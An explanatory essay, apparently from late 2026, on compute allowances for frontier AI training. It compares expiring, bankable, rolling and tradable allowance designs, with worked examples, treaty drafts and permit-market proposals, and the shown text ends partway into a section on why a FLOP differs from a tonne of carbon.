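# Bankable compute budgets for frontier AI training and their incentive effects

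## What a compute allowance is and what banking adds

A compute allowance limits how much computation an AI developer may use to train its most advanced models over a set period, typically a year. The allowance is bankable if a developer that stays under its limit can save the remainder for later. A scheme could also let developers sell allowance to one another, or earn more by doing work the regulator wants, such as safety research. Governments have run comparable schemes for air pollution, in which a power company that emits less than its permits cover can keep the spare permits for another year. For AI, the idea is still a proposal and has not been developed in much detail. Banking matters because it changes developers' incentives. It might reward a company for slowing down, but it might also let that company train one very large model after a period of using little compute.

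### Counting computation

"Compute" is short for computing power, meaning both the machines and the work they do. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which manufacturers use to rate chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second is then the car's speed. A compute allowance resembles the yearly mileage limit in a car lease, which restricts distance regardless of speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by twenty-five zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

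A training run is the job, or linked series of jobs, that produces a model. Thousands of chips process a huge body of data, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Most published estimates of "training compute" cover only the last big run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from broad data. They leave out trial runs and later refinement, and according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for what to count. R&D compute is much broader and includes all the compute a developer uses to make models, including experiments, data generation and failed runs. How much of it a regulator should count against an allowance is a hard question, and the answer greatly affects what an allowance of a given size permits.

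Running a finished model is called inference. One chatbot answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but a popular system gives so many answers that the total can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. External inference serves outside customers, while internal inference is the developer's own use of its models, for instance as coding agents. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical example of how an AI company might report its computing, in which 64 percent goes to research and development that makes models more capable, 19 percent goes to customers, 7 percent sits idle, and safety-related work takes most of the rest. Training and inference can share the same chips, and a company can move chips from one to the other, which complicates the design of an allowance.

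*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the input to AI that governments can most easily control, which is a reason to ration it rather than data or ideas. Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips, in data centres whose size and power demand make most of them easy to detect. Whoever holds the chips can cut a user off, and an inspector can count them and look up how fast each one works. Few firms make these chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the kind that does most AI training, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Algorithms are harder to restrict because they are very easy to copy once published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict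 the RSA encryption method.

These are good reasons to think compute is easier to ration than the alternatives, but they don't show that rationing it is easy. Sastry and colleagues point out that spotting a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. FLOP are also only a proxy for the model capabilities that a regulator cares about. Estimates cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggest that algorithms improve fast enough to match the effect of doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a fixed FLOP limit would permit more capable models each year.

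### Thresholds and allowances

A compute allowance is a quantity of FLOP that a developer can use up. The familiar laws written in FLOP instead set thresholds, which trigger duties when crossed. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents.

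The difference matters when a developer trains more than one model. Suppose a company trains ten models in a year at 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. Under the European threshold, it has the same duties for the tenth model as for the first, and the threshold does not stop it from training an eleventh. Under an allowance of 10^26 FLOP a year, it would have to stop after five. A company that trains nothing above the threshold this year also gains no extra room next year, so banking is possible only once a regulator sets an allowance.

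American bills also set compute thresholds. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would require federal testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and impose fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closer to rationing. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would halt the training of systems that use at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, developers would have no allowance at or above that threshold, and so nothing to bank. Both chambers sent their versions to committee.

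As of the end of November 2026, no enacted or drafted law, at least in the United States, appears to give developers a stock of compute to draw on, whether bankable or not.

### The account

A bankable allowance works like a bank account denominated in FLOP. At the end of each period the regulator would update every developer's account by one rule:

next balance = c × (balance + allowance − use + net transfers + net conversions)

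The sum in brackets is what the developer has left at the end of the period: its opening balance plus the new allowance, minus the FLOP it spent, adjusted for net transfers and net conversions. Net transfers are the allowance it bought or received as a gift, minus what it sold or gave away, and they sum to zero across all developers. Net conversions are the allowance it gained or lost by exchanging one kind of allowance for another, or gained by doing approved work. For example, a developer might show the regulator that it had completed agreed safety research and receive extra training FLOP at a set rate.

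The carry-over rate, c, is the share of unused allowance, including any saved from earlier years, that a developer can carry into the next year. If c = 1, the developer keeps all of it, and if c = 0, the scheme is an ordinary yearly limit with no banking. At rates in between, the developer loses part of its savings each year, so allowance saved for two years is reduced twice.

Some schemes might also allow borrowing, in which a developer uses a later period's allowance early and its balance goes below zero. Without borrowing, the most a developer can use in a period is its balance plus that period's allowance, adjusted for transfers and conversions.

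Saving and selling allowances change the timing and concentration of training, but not the total compute available. If a regulator gives ten developers equal yearly allowances for three years, and c is 1, together they can spend at most thirty yearly allowances over that time, however they save or trade them. Exchanging safety work for allowance can raise the total, because it creates training FLOP that the regulator had not issued. Banking itself therefore gives a regulator little reason for concern if it cares only about total frontier training over several years, but more reason if it worries about the largest single model or about all developers spending in the same year.

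### A developer with 10^27 FLOP a year

Take, as an illustration, a developer with an allowance of 10^27 FLOP a year, a hundred times the European threshold. It starts with an empty account, cannot borrow, and neither trades nor converts. If it spends everything each year, its largest run in any one year is at most 10^27 FLOP, and smaller in practice if experiments and failed runs draw on the same account. Now suppose that it saves its whole allowance for two years. What it can spend in the third year depends on c (all figures in units of 10^27 FLOP):

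| Carry-over rate | Balance at start of year 2 | Balance at start of year 3 | Most it can spend in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| c = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With full carry-over, the developer can save its allowance for two years and put 3 × 10^27 FLOP into one run in the third. It could do a smaller run sooner by buying allowance. If a rival with the same allowance sold it a full year's worth, it could use 2 × 10^27 FLOP in the first year. The carry-over example shows the limit of what the rule permits, and few companies would want to go two years without any frontier training.

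One training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP draws the same amount from a developer's account as three runs of 10^27, but it will probably produce a more capable model than any of the three. Models become more accurate fairly predictably as training runs grow, and occasionally a new ability seems to appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how tests are scored, since a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual improvement. Even if they are right, the larger run produces the stronger model. A regulator could respond with a per-run cap, which limits the size of any single training run regardless of the developer's balance.

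A saved balance is a legal right to compute later, not a store of computation. A chip that stands idle for an hour has lost that hour for good, so the developer can use its balance only if it has the chips at that later time. Similarly, a driver who carries forward ten thousand unused miles on a car lease still needs a car, and enough days in the year, to drive them.

Assume, again as an illustration, that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second during training, roughly what Nvidia's H100 reaches at 40 percent of its rated speed. Using 10^27 FLOP over a full year then takes about 79,000 chips. Using 3 × 10^27 FLOP takes about 238,000 chips over a year, or about 950,000 if the run has to finish in three months. A developer that saves its allowance for two years has to own or rent these chips in the third year, when others may want them too, and Sastry and colleagues observe that two users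 cannot have the same computing power at the same time.

In years when a developer saves its allowance, its existing chips can still serve customers or do any other work that the rules do not charge to the account. The developer therefore gives up less by saving than it first appears, and a growing balance does not necessarily mean that its data centres are idle.

### Why the question arose in 2026

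On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems would soon do most of the research that produces better AI systems, faster than people could understand or control the results.

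The letter's signatories wanted the ability to brake if necessary but did not ask for a pause. Their central point, The Decoder reported, was that competition puts every company and every country under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials and that his company had helped with the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

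The letter did not specify what the brake would act on. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called "pacing" vague and proposed thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. About a week after the letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and to safety research. Later proposals from the companies' leaders mostly concern what models can do. A compute allowance is another possible brake, and any version needs a rule for what happens to the part a developer does not use.

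Two recent decisions show why it could matter whether unused compute carries over. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI said pausing the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September had hurt its competitive position. If a yearly allowance lapses, a company that waits until January loses whatever compute it did not use by the end of December, whereas a bankable allowance would let it use that compute when it resumes.

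## The case for allowances that expire

Supporters of expiring allowances can accept that a company may lose some of its allowance when it delays training for safety, because they want a ceiling that holds at all times. Some think the danger comes from the largest training run, others from how fast models improve. In either case, the regulator picks a level it considers tolerable for one period, and a developer with banked allowance can exceed it.

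None of the main proposals of this kind has a carry-over rule. The objection to banking follows from what the proposed limits are meant to achieve.

### A ceiling on every run

The strictest proposals limit each training run separately and set no yearly total. Miotti and a co-author drafted an early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It would require states to ban everyone, civilian or military, from developing, using or possessing an AI system that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra duties. It would also ban human-level and superhuman AI, however little compute it takes.

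States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit and could change it. Miotti expects it to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. A new international agency would eventually take over the adjustments. It could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

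The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a much longer draft in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with a halt that could last decades. The proposal is still current. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) came out in May, and in July Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement in a conference's proceedings, conceding that the political will for it does not yet exist. The two drafts use similar numbers:

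| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | More than 10^24 FLOP | More than 10^24 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
| Allowed with safeguards or approval | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP up to the limits above |
| Free of treaty limits | Less than 10^21 FLOP | Less than 10^22 FLOP |

MIRI's lower limit for further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and released many of them openly. Nobody can recall those models, but governments could still stop developers from making large improvements to them.

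For a run in the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The coalition's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would end after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. The body could also allow runs above the limit for uses it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

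Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much compute their training uses, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing it afterwards may be too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train the next one. They also think that superintelligence built with today's methods could cause human extinction, so they want a limit that developers never break. A low average over several years would not help if one large training run in the final year were enough to build it.

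Arms control offers a precedent for this kind of ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap applied to each test, so a country that tested nothing one year could not conduct a 300-kiloton test the next.

Companies have used dozens of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP without catastrophe, so that figure does not mark where AI becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose it partly to leave room for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, slightly faster than the nine-month doubling mentioned earlier. For the same reason, they would restrict research into better training methods, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

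A regulator could also keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests doing so whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with fewer FLOP than the previous best. Saved allowance would conflict with this system, because the regulator issued it when each FLOP achieved less. At a threefold gain in efficiency each year, a FLOP saved for two years achieves as much as nine did when it was issued.

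### A limit on the speed of research

A limit on each run says little about how many experiments a company may do, and those experiments produce most of the improvements in algorithms. The writer Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, published in June 2026, therefore proposes a limit on all of a company's R&D compute. His scheme has three layers:

- a hard cap on the R&D compute that each company may use in a year
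- a tax on R&D compute below the cap, at a rate that rises as the company gets closer to it
- a per-run cap as a backstop

The tax would start at a level high enough to spare small developers, and a company with an approved safety case could receive a larger yearly cap.

Calero matches each instrument to a kind of harm. A hard cap suits harm that might arrive suddenly once models pass a certain level, such as losing control of an AI system. A tax suits harm that grows gradually, such as social disruption, and it lets the most valuable research continue at a price. A tax weakens as companies become willing to pay more.

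The per-run cap is there because an expiring yearly allowance alone limits the largest run only loosely, since a company could put the whole allowance into one model. Calero estimates that a final training run takes about a tenth of a company's R&D compute, though he notes that the figure rests mainly on one company in one year. If the estimate is right, a company could make its largest run almost ten times bigger by giving up its experiments, without using more compute in total.

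All three limits could change as evidence came in. Calero prefers a slowly rising cap over a complete stop because of what he calls a critical window, the range of AI capability just before models become dangerous, where preparation does the most good. In that window, safety researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear and use those systems to speed up their own work. A slowdown should therefore increase the time that AI spends in the window, which a pause that comes too early doesn't do.

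Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability is now at 20 on some scale and rises by ten points a year, and that the critical window runs from 40 to 50. Without intervention, AI enters the window in two years and leaves it a year later. A six-month pause today delays both dates by six months, so people still have only one year inside the window. A cap that halves the rate of progress once AI reaches 40 gives them two years.

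An early pause could even shorten the time available. Chips and algorithms keep improving while large training runs are paused, and developers can use all those improvements at once when the pause ends, an effect called overhang. If progress in the example then ran at twelve points a year, AI would pass through the window in ten months. Calero makes this criticism of the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in an open letter after GPT-4's release.

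Calero's argument depends on knowing roughly where the window is, and he admits people may not recognise it even while in it. A rising cap suits that uncertainty better than a pause, because the regulator can tighten or loosen it as evidence appears. He still thinks a full pause could be right in some cases, for example if harm would arrive very abruptly or dangerous capabilities would emerge without warning. He is also unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable.

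### How savings would break the limit

Carry-over would let companies get ahead of a schedule of rising allowances. Suppose a regulator raises each company's yearly allowance by half each year, from 1 × 10^27 FLOP in the first year to 1.5 × 10^27 in the second and 2.25 × 10^27 in the third. With full carry-over, a company that saved everything for two years could use 4.75 × 10^27 FLOP in the third, which is more than the schedule allows in any single year until the fifth.

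The company would have done no frontier research in the first two years, so its total would be no higher than the regulator intended. But if the critical window comes in the third year, the quiet period comes too early to help much, and the burst of research comes when people most need time. Several companies could do this at once, since they face the same schedule and may all expect better algorithms and chips in the third year. To judge how fast the field might move in a given year, the regulator would then need to know how much compute each company had saved and when it planned to use it.

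A per-run cap would answer part of this objection, because anyone worried only about the largest run would then have little reason to oppose banking. It would not address concerns about the pace of research, since the company could still use its banked compute for more experiments and more runs, each within the cap.

Calero also doubts that the trading systems used for carbon emissions suit AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but a FLOP at a leading AI company may matter much more than one at a start-up. The difference in timing is at least as important. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that it matters little whether a factory emits a tonne this year or next, but delaying a training run by a year could matter a great deal if governments and safety researchers need that time to prepare.

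This is a good argument for a limit that binds in every period, provided the danger depends on size or speed. It is a much weaker argument for making unused allowance expire on a fixed date. That rule stops developers from going faster than the regulator wants, but it also penalises a company that chooses to go slower.

### The rush before the deadline

The main practical drawback of an expiring budget is that it rewards people for using up what is left before the deadline. For example, a government agency that does not know what it will need later in the year keeps some money in reserve. As the year ends, it has to spend the reserve or lose it, even if its remaining ideas are poor.

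*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) tested this with US federal procurement data. Spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Year-end IT projects also had substantially lower quality ratings. The surge could have had harmless causes, such as Congress approving budgets late, but the lower ratings suggest that agencies were also buying things they needed less or had planned badly.

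AI developers would have a similar reason to hold some allowance back. Training runs fail, and if a run crashed in October after using up the rest of a company's allowance, the company could not repeat it until January. A company that held some back and had no failures would reach December with unused FLOP.

A developer would find an expiring allowance harder to use up than an agency finds an expiring budget. An agency can sign five weeks' worth of contracts in a week, but a developer can compute only as fast as its chips allow. If a developer with an allowance of 10^27 FLOP copied the federal pattern exactly, it would need about 74,000 of the chips assumed in the earlier illustration in an ordinary week and about 362,000 in the last week. A large company might have that many, but most would be serving customers. The company would lose that income if it used them for training, whereas an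 agency gives up very little by spending money it is about to lose.

For these reasons, the surge in training would probably be smaller than the one Liebman and Mahoney found, but it could still be large enough to matter. In the same example, the last week alone accounts for almost 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly nine times the European threshold.

The harm would also differ. A bad software project wastes public money, while a useless training run mostly wastes electricity and chip time and adds little danger. A useful run that starts too early is the more serious risk. A company might begin training in November with weak security or unfinished safety tests because it would lose part of its allowance by waiting until January. The procurement data show that a deadline can affect the quality of what people choose as well as its timing, but they cannot show how often companies would start training too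 early.

This problem arises with yearly budgets such as Calero's, but not with a pure ceiling on each run, like those in the treaty drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues. Neither draft gives developers a yearly quantity to use up, so a developer that waits until January can still do the same run.

### Shorter and rolling periods

Calero's tax would already discourage some of the December rush to use up allowances. The last FLOP below the cap carry the highest rate, so a company would be less likely to use its remaining allowance on something of little value. The tax also rewards a company for staying below the cap, which an untaxed expiring allowance does not.

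A regulator could also shorten the period. Four quarterly allowances of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP add up to the same yearly total as one allowance of 10^27, but a developer has less to lose at each deadline and waits at most three months for the next allowance. However, large training runs can take months, and a developer might have to stretch one over several quarters to stay within the limit. It would also face four deadlines a year.

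A rolling limit prevents a developer from using more than its allowance in any twelve consecutive months. This closes a gap in calendar-year limits, which allow a double-sized run even without carry-over. Under a calendar-year limit, a developer could save its whole allowance until October, start training then, and continue until March on the next year's allowance. With an allowance of 10^27 FLOP a year and about 320,000 chips, it could put 2 × 10^27 FLOP into one model, but a rolling limit would hold that run to 10^27 FLOP.

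Developers also lose much less from short delays under a rolling limit. Suppose a developer normally uses a twelfth of its yearly allowance each month but stops for November and December to improve its security. Under a calendar-year limit, it permanently loses a sixth of that allowance. Under a rolling limit, it has used only nine-twelfths in the eleven months before January, so it can use three-twelfths in January. That covers January's normal work and everything it missed, if it has enough chips.

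This gives supporters of expiring allowances a fairly good answer to the problem of short safety pauses. The developer can catch up, but it never uses more than one year's allowance in any twelve months. But a developer that trains nothing for two years can use only one full allowance afterwards, the same as if it had waited one year.

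## The case for allowances that can be saved and sold

A rolling limit helps a developer catch up after a short pause, but it leaves the regulator to decide how much compute each company may use. One company may get more than it can use well while another runs out. Supporters of tradable permits want the regulator to set only the total. Companies would then decide through trading who uses it and, if the rules let them save permits, when. The argument comes from pollution control, and it may fit AI less well.

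### How trade divides a fixed total

A developer puts its first FLOP to the most profitable use it has, so each extra FLOP is worth less to it than the one before. Two developers with equal allowances will rarely value the next FLOP equally, since one may have a promising design and the other may have run out of good ideas. If the next FLOP is worth more to one of them, both gain from a sale at a price between their two valuations. As they trade, the buyer moves on to less valuable uses and the seller gives up more valuable ones, so they stop when the next FLOP is worth the same to both.

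Suppose a regulator gives two developers, Ash and Elm, ten units each, where a unit is 10^26 FLOP. Once Ash has used q units, the next one is worth 100 − 4q million dollars to it, net of chip and power costs. For Elm, the next one is worth 60 − 4q million dollars. When both have used their ten units, another is worth $60 million to Ash and $20 million to Elm.

Elm sells Ash five units at $40 million each. Ash now uses fifteen units and Elm uses five, and the next unit is worth $40 million to each of them. Ash has paid $200 million for computing worth $250 million to it, and Elm has received that $200 million for computing worth $150 million to it. Each is $50 million better off, and together they still use twenty units.

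The regulator didn't need to know either company's plans, and a different initial allocation would have led to the same result. If the regulator had given all twenty units to Elm, Ash would have bought fifteen of them at the same price. If it had auctioned them, Ash would still have ended up with fifteen and Elm with five, and the public would have received $800 million. The way a regulator hands out permits therefore determines who gets the money but not who does the computing, provided that no company is large enough to move the price by itself.

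"Worth" here means profit. Trade lets developers meet a given cap at the lowest cost to themselves, but that is not evidence that the cap is right or that Ash can safely use 50% more compute than the regulator first gave it.

### Trade between years

The same reasoning applies when one company banks allowances from one year to the next. Elm's figures could describe a developer's first year and Ash's its second, when it will have better algorithms. If its allowance expires, the developer uses its last unit in the first year on something worth $20 million and turns down a project worth $60 million in the second. If it can save, it keeps five units for the second year and gains $100 million over the two years without using more compute in total.

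In practice, the developer would save slightly less, about 4.5 units at an interest rate of 10 percent, because money next year is worth less than money now. A low carry-over rate has a larger effect. If the regulator cancels half of all savings, the developer saves only two units (ignoring interest) and has one left for the second year.

When the more valuable year comes first, the developer would want to borrow instead. The economist Jonathan Rubin showed in 1996 that firms free to bank and borrow pollution permits can meet a limit over several years at the lowest total cost. An AI regulator that wants more time before powerful systems arrive still has a reason to treat the two differently, because banking delays computation while borrowing brings it forward. A company that borrows might also go bankrupt or lobby for relief before it has to return the allowances.

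Saving and selling also affect the industry's pace differently. If Anthropic sold the allowance it will not use during its six-week delay, the delay would be cheaper for Anthropic, but a competitor might train with that allowance in the same six weeks, in which case the industry as a whole would not slow down. If Anthropic saved the allowance, total frontier training would fall during the delay and rise later. Someone who likes banking because it reduces what developers lose by being cautious could reasonably oppose sales, at least of allowance that a developer frees up by pausing.

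### Three proposals, three caps

In 2026, several authors proposed permit markets for AI, but they disagree about what to ration. Christoph proposes rationing large training runs in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website that gives his own views. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose rationing the running of finished models. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, describes a future in which governments ration new hardware.

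| | What it caps | How companies get permits | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Auctions and trade | Rewarding safer development |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for serving customers | Free of charge, then trade | Saving energy and helping smaller companies |
| Plan A | Production of AI chips and robots | Auctions and trade | Slowing economic upheaval and sharing the gains |

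### Training permits weighted by risk

Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes from their size in FLOP and other signs of what the model might be able to do. It would cap the total compute for such runs over a set period, and a developer would need permits for each run. Independent evaluators would assess the developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would feed into a risk multiplier:

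permits needed = risk multiplier × FLOP used

Christoph gives no figures, but suppose a developer with strong safeguards gets a multiplier of 0.8 and one with weak safeguards gets 1.5. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the careful developer needs permits for 4 × 10^26 and the careless one for 7.5 × 10^26. At the $40 million per unit that Ash paid, the difference is $140 million. The careless developer could spend almost that much on better safeguards and still save money on this one run.

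With a multiplier, the cap no longer fixes the number of FLOP. If the regulator issues permits for 2 × 10^27, developers can use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP when all of them score 0.8, but only about 1.3 × 10^27 when all of them score 1.5. This variation is sensible if the evaluators measure danger well. If they become lenient, frontier training will grow even if the regulator issues no new permits.

Christoph prefers to regulate compute partly because judging a model's capabilities is subjective, while cloud companies already log and bill every hour of chip time. But his multiplier brings back much of that subjectivity. He compares it with the rule that banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and he accepts that companies may try to game either system. An AI company might, for example, split a large run into pieces that each stay below the threshold. Random audits and rising penalties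 are meant to make cheating cost more than complying.

He also cites Europe's carbon market, which issued too many permits when it began in 2005, causing prices to crash. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. This shows that a badly designed permit market can recover, but it is weaker evidence for trading itself, because cheaper renewable power and other factors also reduced emissions.

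The article has no rule for unused permits, but letting developers save them would suit the multiplier well. Suppose a developer holds permits for 6 × 10^26 FLOP and has a multiplier of 1.5. It can use 4 × 10^26 FLOP now. If it waits until better security earns it a multiplier of 0.8, the same permits cover 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If permits expired, it would have to improve its security before the deadline to get this benefit from that year's permits.

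### Permits for serving customers

Bornstein and Bedi instead want AI companies to use less energy and smaller companies to earn money by being efficient. Their cap covers only inference for consumers, because they think a cap on development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. By their conservative estimate, OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer prompts, an amount the largest training runs were approaching when they wrote.

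Each company would receive a free allowance of power every year:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

A company's allowance is its output multiplied by a benchmark and an assistance factor. Output is the number of FLOP the company normally runs, the benchmark is the electricity an efficient company needs per FLOP, and the assistance factor is 1 unless the regulator wants to favour or penalise a company. The company may run as many FLOP as its allowance of electricity can power. For example, a company that normally runs 10^27 FLOP a year and needs 20 percent less electricity per FLOP than the benchmark could run 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, or stay at 10^27 and sell a fifth of its allowance.

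This differs from the fixed total in the Ash and Elm example, because a company that gains customers also gains allowance. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, which they say would reduce the total number of FLOP. Their formula does not guarantee that, because if the benchmark and a company's own power needs both fall by half, the company may run as many FLOP as before.

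They do prove a result about how much a company would choose to compute. In their model, a company weighs better performance against the cost of computing. If it uses x FLOP, its error is x^(−k), where k sets how quickly performance improves, and each FLOP costs a. Without permits, the company's best choice is

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

If it can buy or sell permits at a price of b per FLOP, the best choice becomes

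x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The second figure is smaller whenever b is above zero. Even a company with spare permits uses fewer FLOP, because it can't sell the permits it uses. If a permit costs as much as the computing itself, the company cuts its use by 29 percent when k is 1 and by 47 percent when k is 0.1. The size of its allowance isn't in the formula and affects only how many permits it buys or sells, as with Ash and Elm.

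The proof assumes that each FLOP costs the same and that the permit price is fixed and positive. Within the model, a tax of b per FLOP would cut computing by the same amount. In a real market, a regulator that issued too many permits would push their price, and with it the reduction in computing, towards zero.

The model also covers only one year, so it leaves out a problem with the free allowances. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the European Union's carbon market measures output with a two-year rolling average. If an AI regulator did the same, a company at the benchmark that used an extra FLOP this year would receive about half a FLOP of extra allowance in each of the next two years. This would make up for nearly all the allowance it had used, so the company would have little reason to compute less, though it would still gain by using less power per FLOP.

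Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save any amount of surplus allowances for any length of time, so the carry-over rate in the account described earlier is 1. Companies could not use these savings for a giant training run, because training does not draw on the account. A cap on inference might encourage training, because a company that has to buy permits to serve more customers may earn more by moving some chips to research. AI Futures Project's August proposal to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers would discourage that shift.

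### Permits for chips and robots

AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the passage on permits. Countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the production of robots and compute. They auction permits to build either, and buyers can trade the permits freely.

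The cap grows quickly, by up to fourfold a year according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review on the forum LessWrong. The American cap reaches 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips by 2032. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe countries using compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. That figure probably refers to the whole economy, which in the scenario grows by about 85 percent a year around 2032.

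A permit to build a chip is very different from a permit to use a FLOP, because the chip keeps working for years. If each of those 5 billion chips sustains the 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second assumed earlier, together they can do 10^27 FLOP in about eight minutes, so the permits would hardly restrict any single training run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a separate ceiling on what AI systems can do is meant to provide that restriction. Under the plan, both countries raise the ceiling together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most talented humans.

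The permits address the speed of economic change. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 percent a year and a Chinese one growing by 100 percent. After ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's, and that prospect could start an arms race.

Whatever the rule for unused permits, companies can also save hardware, so an overhang like the one Calero described would build up under the capability ceiling. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement collapsed, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. To address this, Plan A calls for the new data centres to be destroyed if the deal breaks down.

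Governments pay out the proceeds as a Citizen's Dividend. *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the dividend at $45,000 for 2032 and the price of a robot permit at about $200,000. If the American government sold permits for all 80 million robots at that price in one year, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The two figures are therefore roughly consistent, although they depend on extraordinary demand for robots. The reviewer thinks the permit price would be higher.

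Growiec and colleagues describe the scheme as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. A few companies would still own the hardware, but everyone would receive some of the money. They think owners would find the scheme harder to evade than an ordinary tax because the state collects payment before anyone builds the machine.

Trade cannot settle how large each country's starting share should be. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, but the United States would object to limits based on the number each country already has. Two governments would also fight hard over starting shares of compute. In the Ash and Elm example, the starting shares didn't affect who did the computing, but they moved hundreds of millions of dollars from one company to the other.

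Plan A might later extend permits to ordinary electronics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's current phones and computers, which is too many for anyone to assemble in secret now. If production were on track to reach about twice today's level, governments could cap consumer chips and make the permits tradable, or they could require chips that can't train AI and leave their production uncapped.

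### Why a FLOP is not like a tonne of carbon

Calero objected to carbon-style trading on the grounds that a FLOP at a leading AI company may matter much more than one at a start-up. This is a serious problem for the gains-from-trade argument, because permits go to whoever will pay most, which is often the company closest to the frontier.

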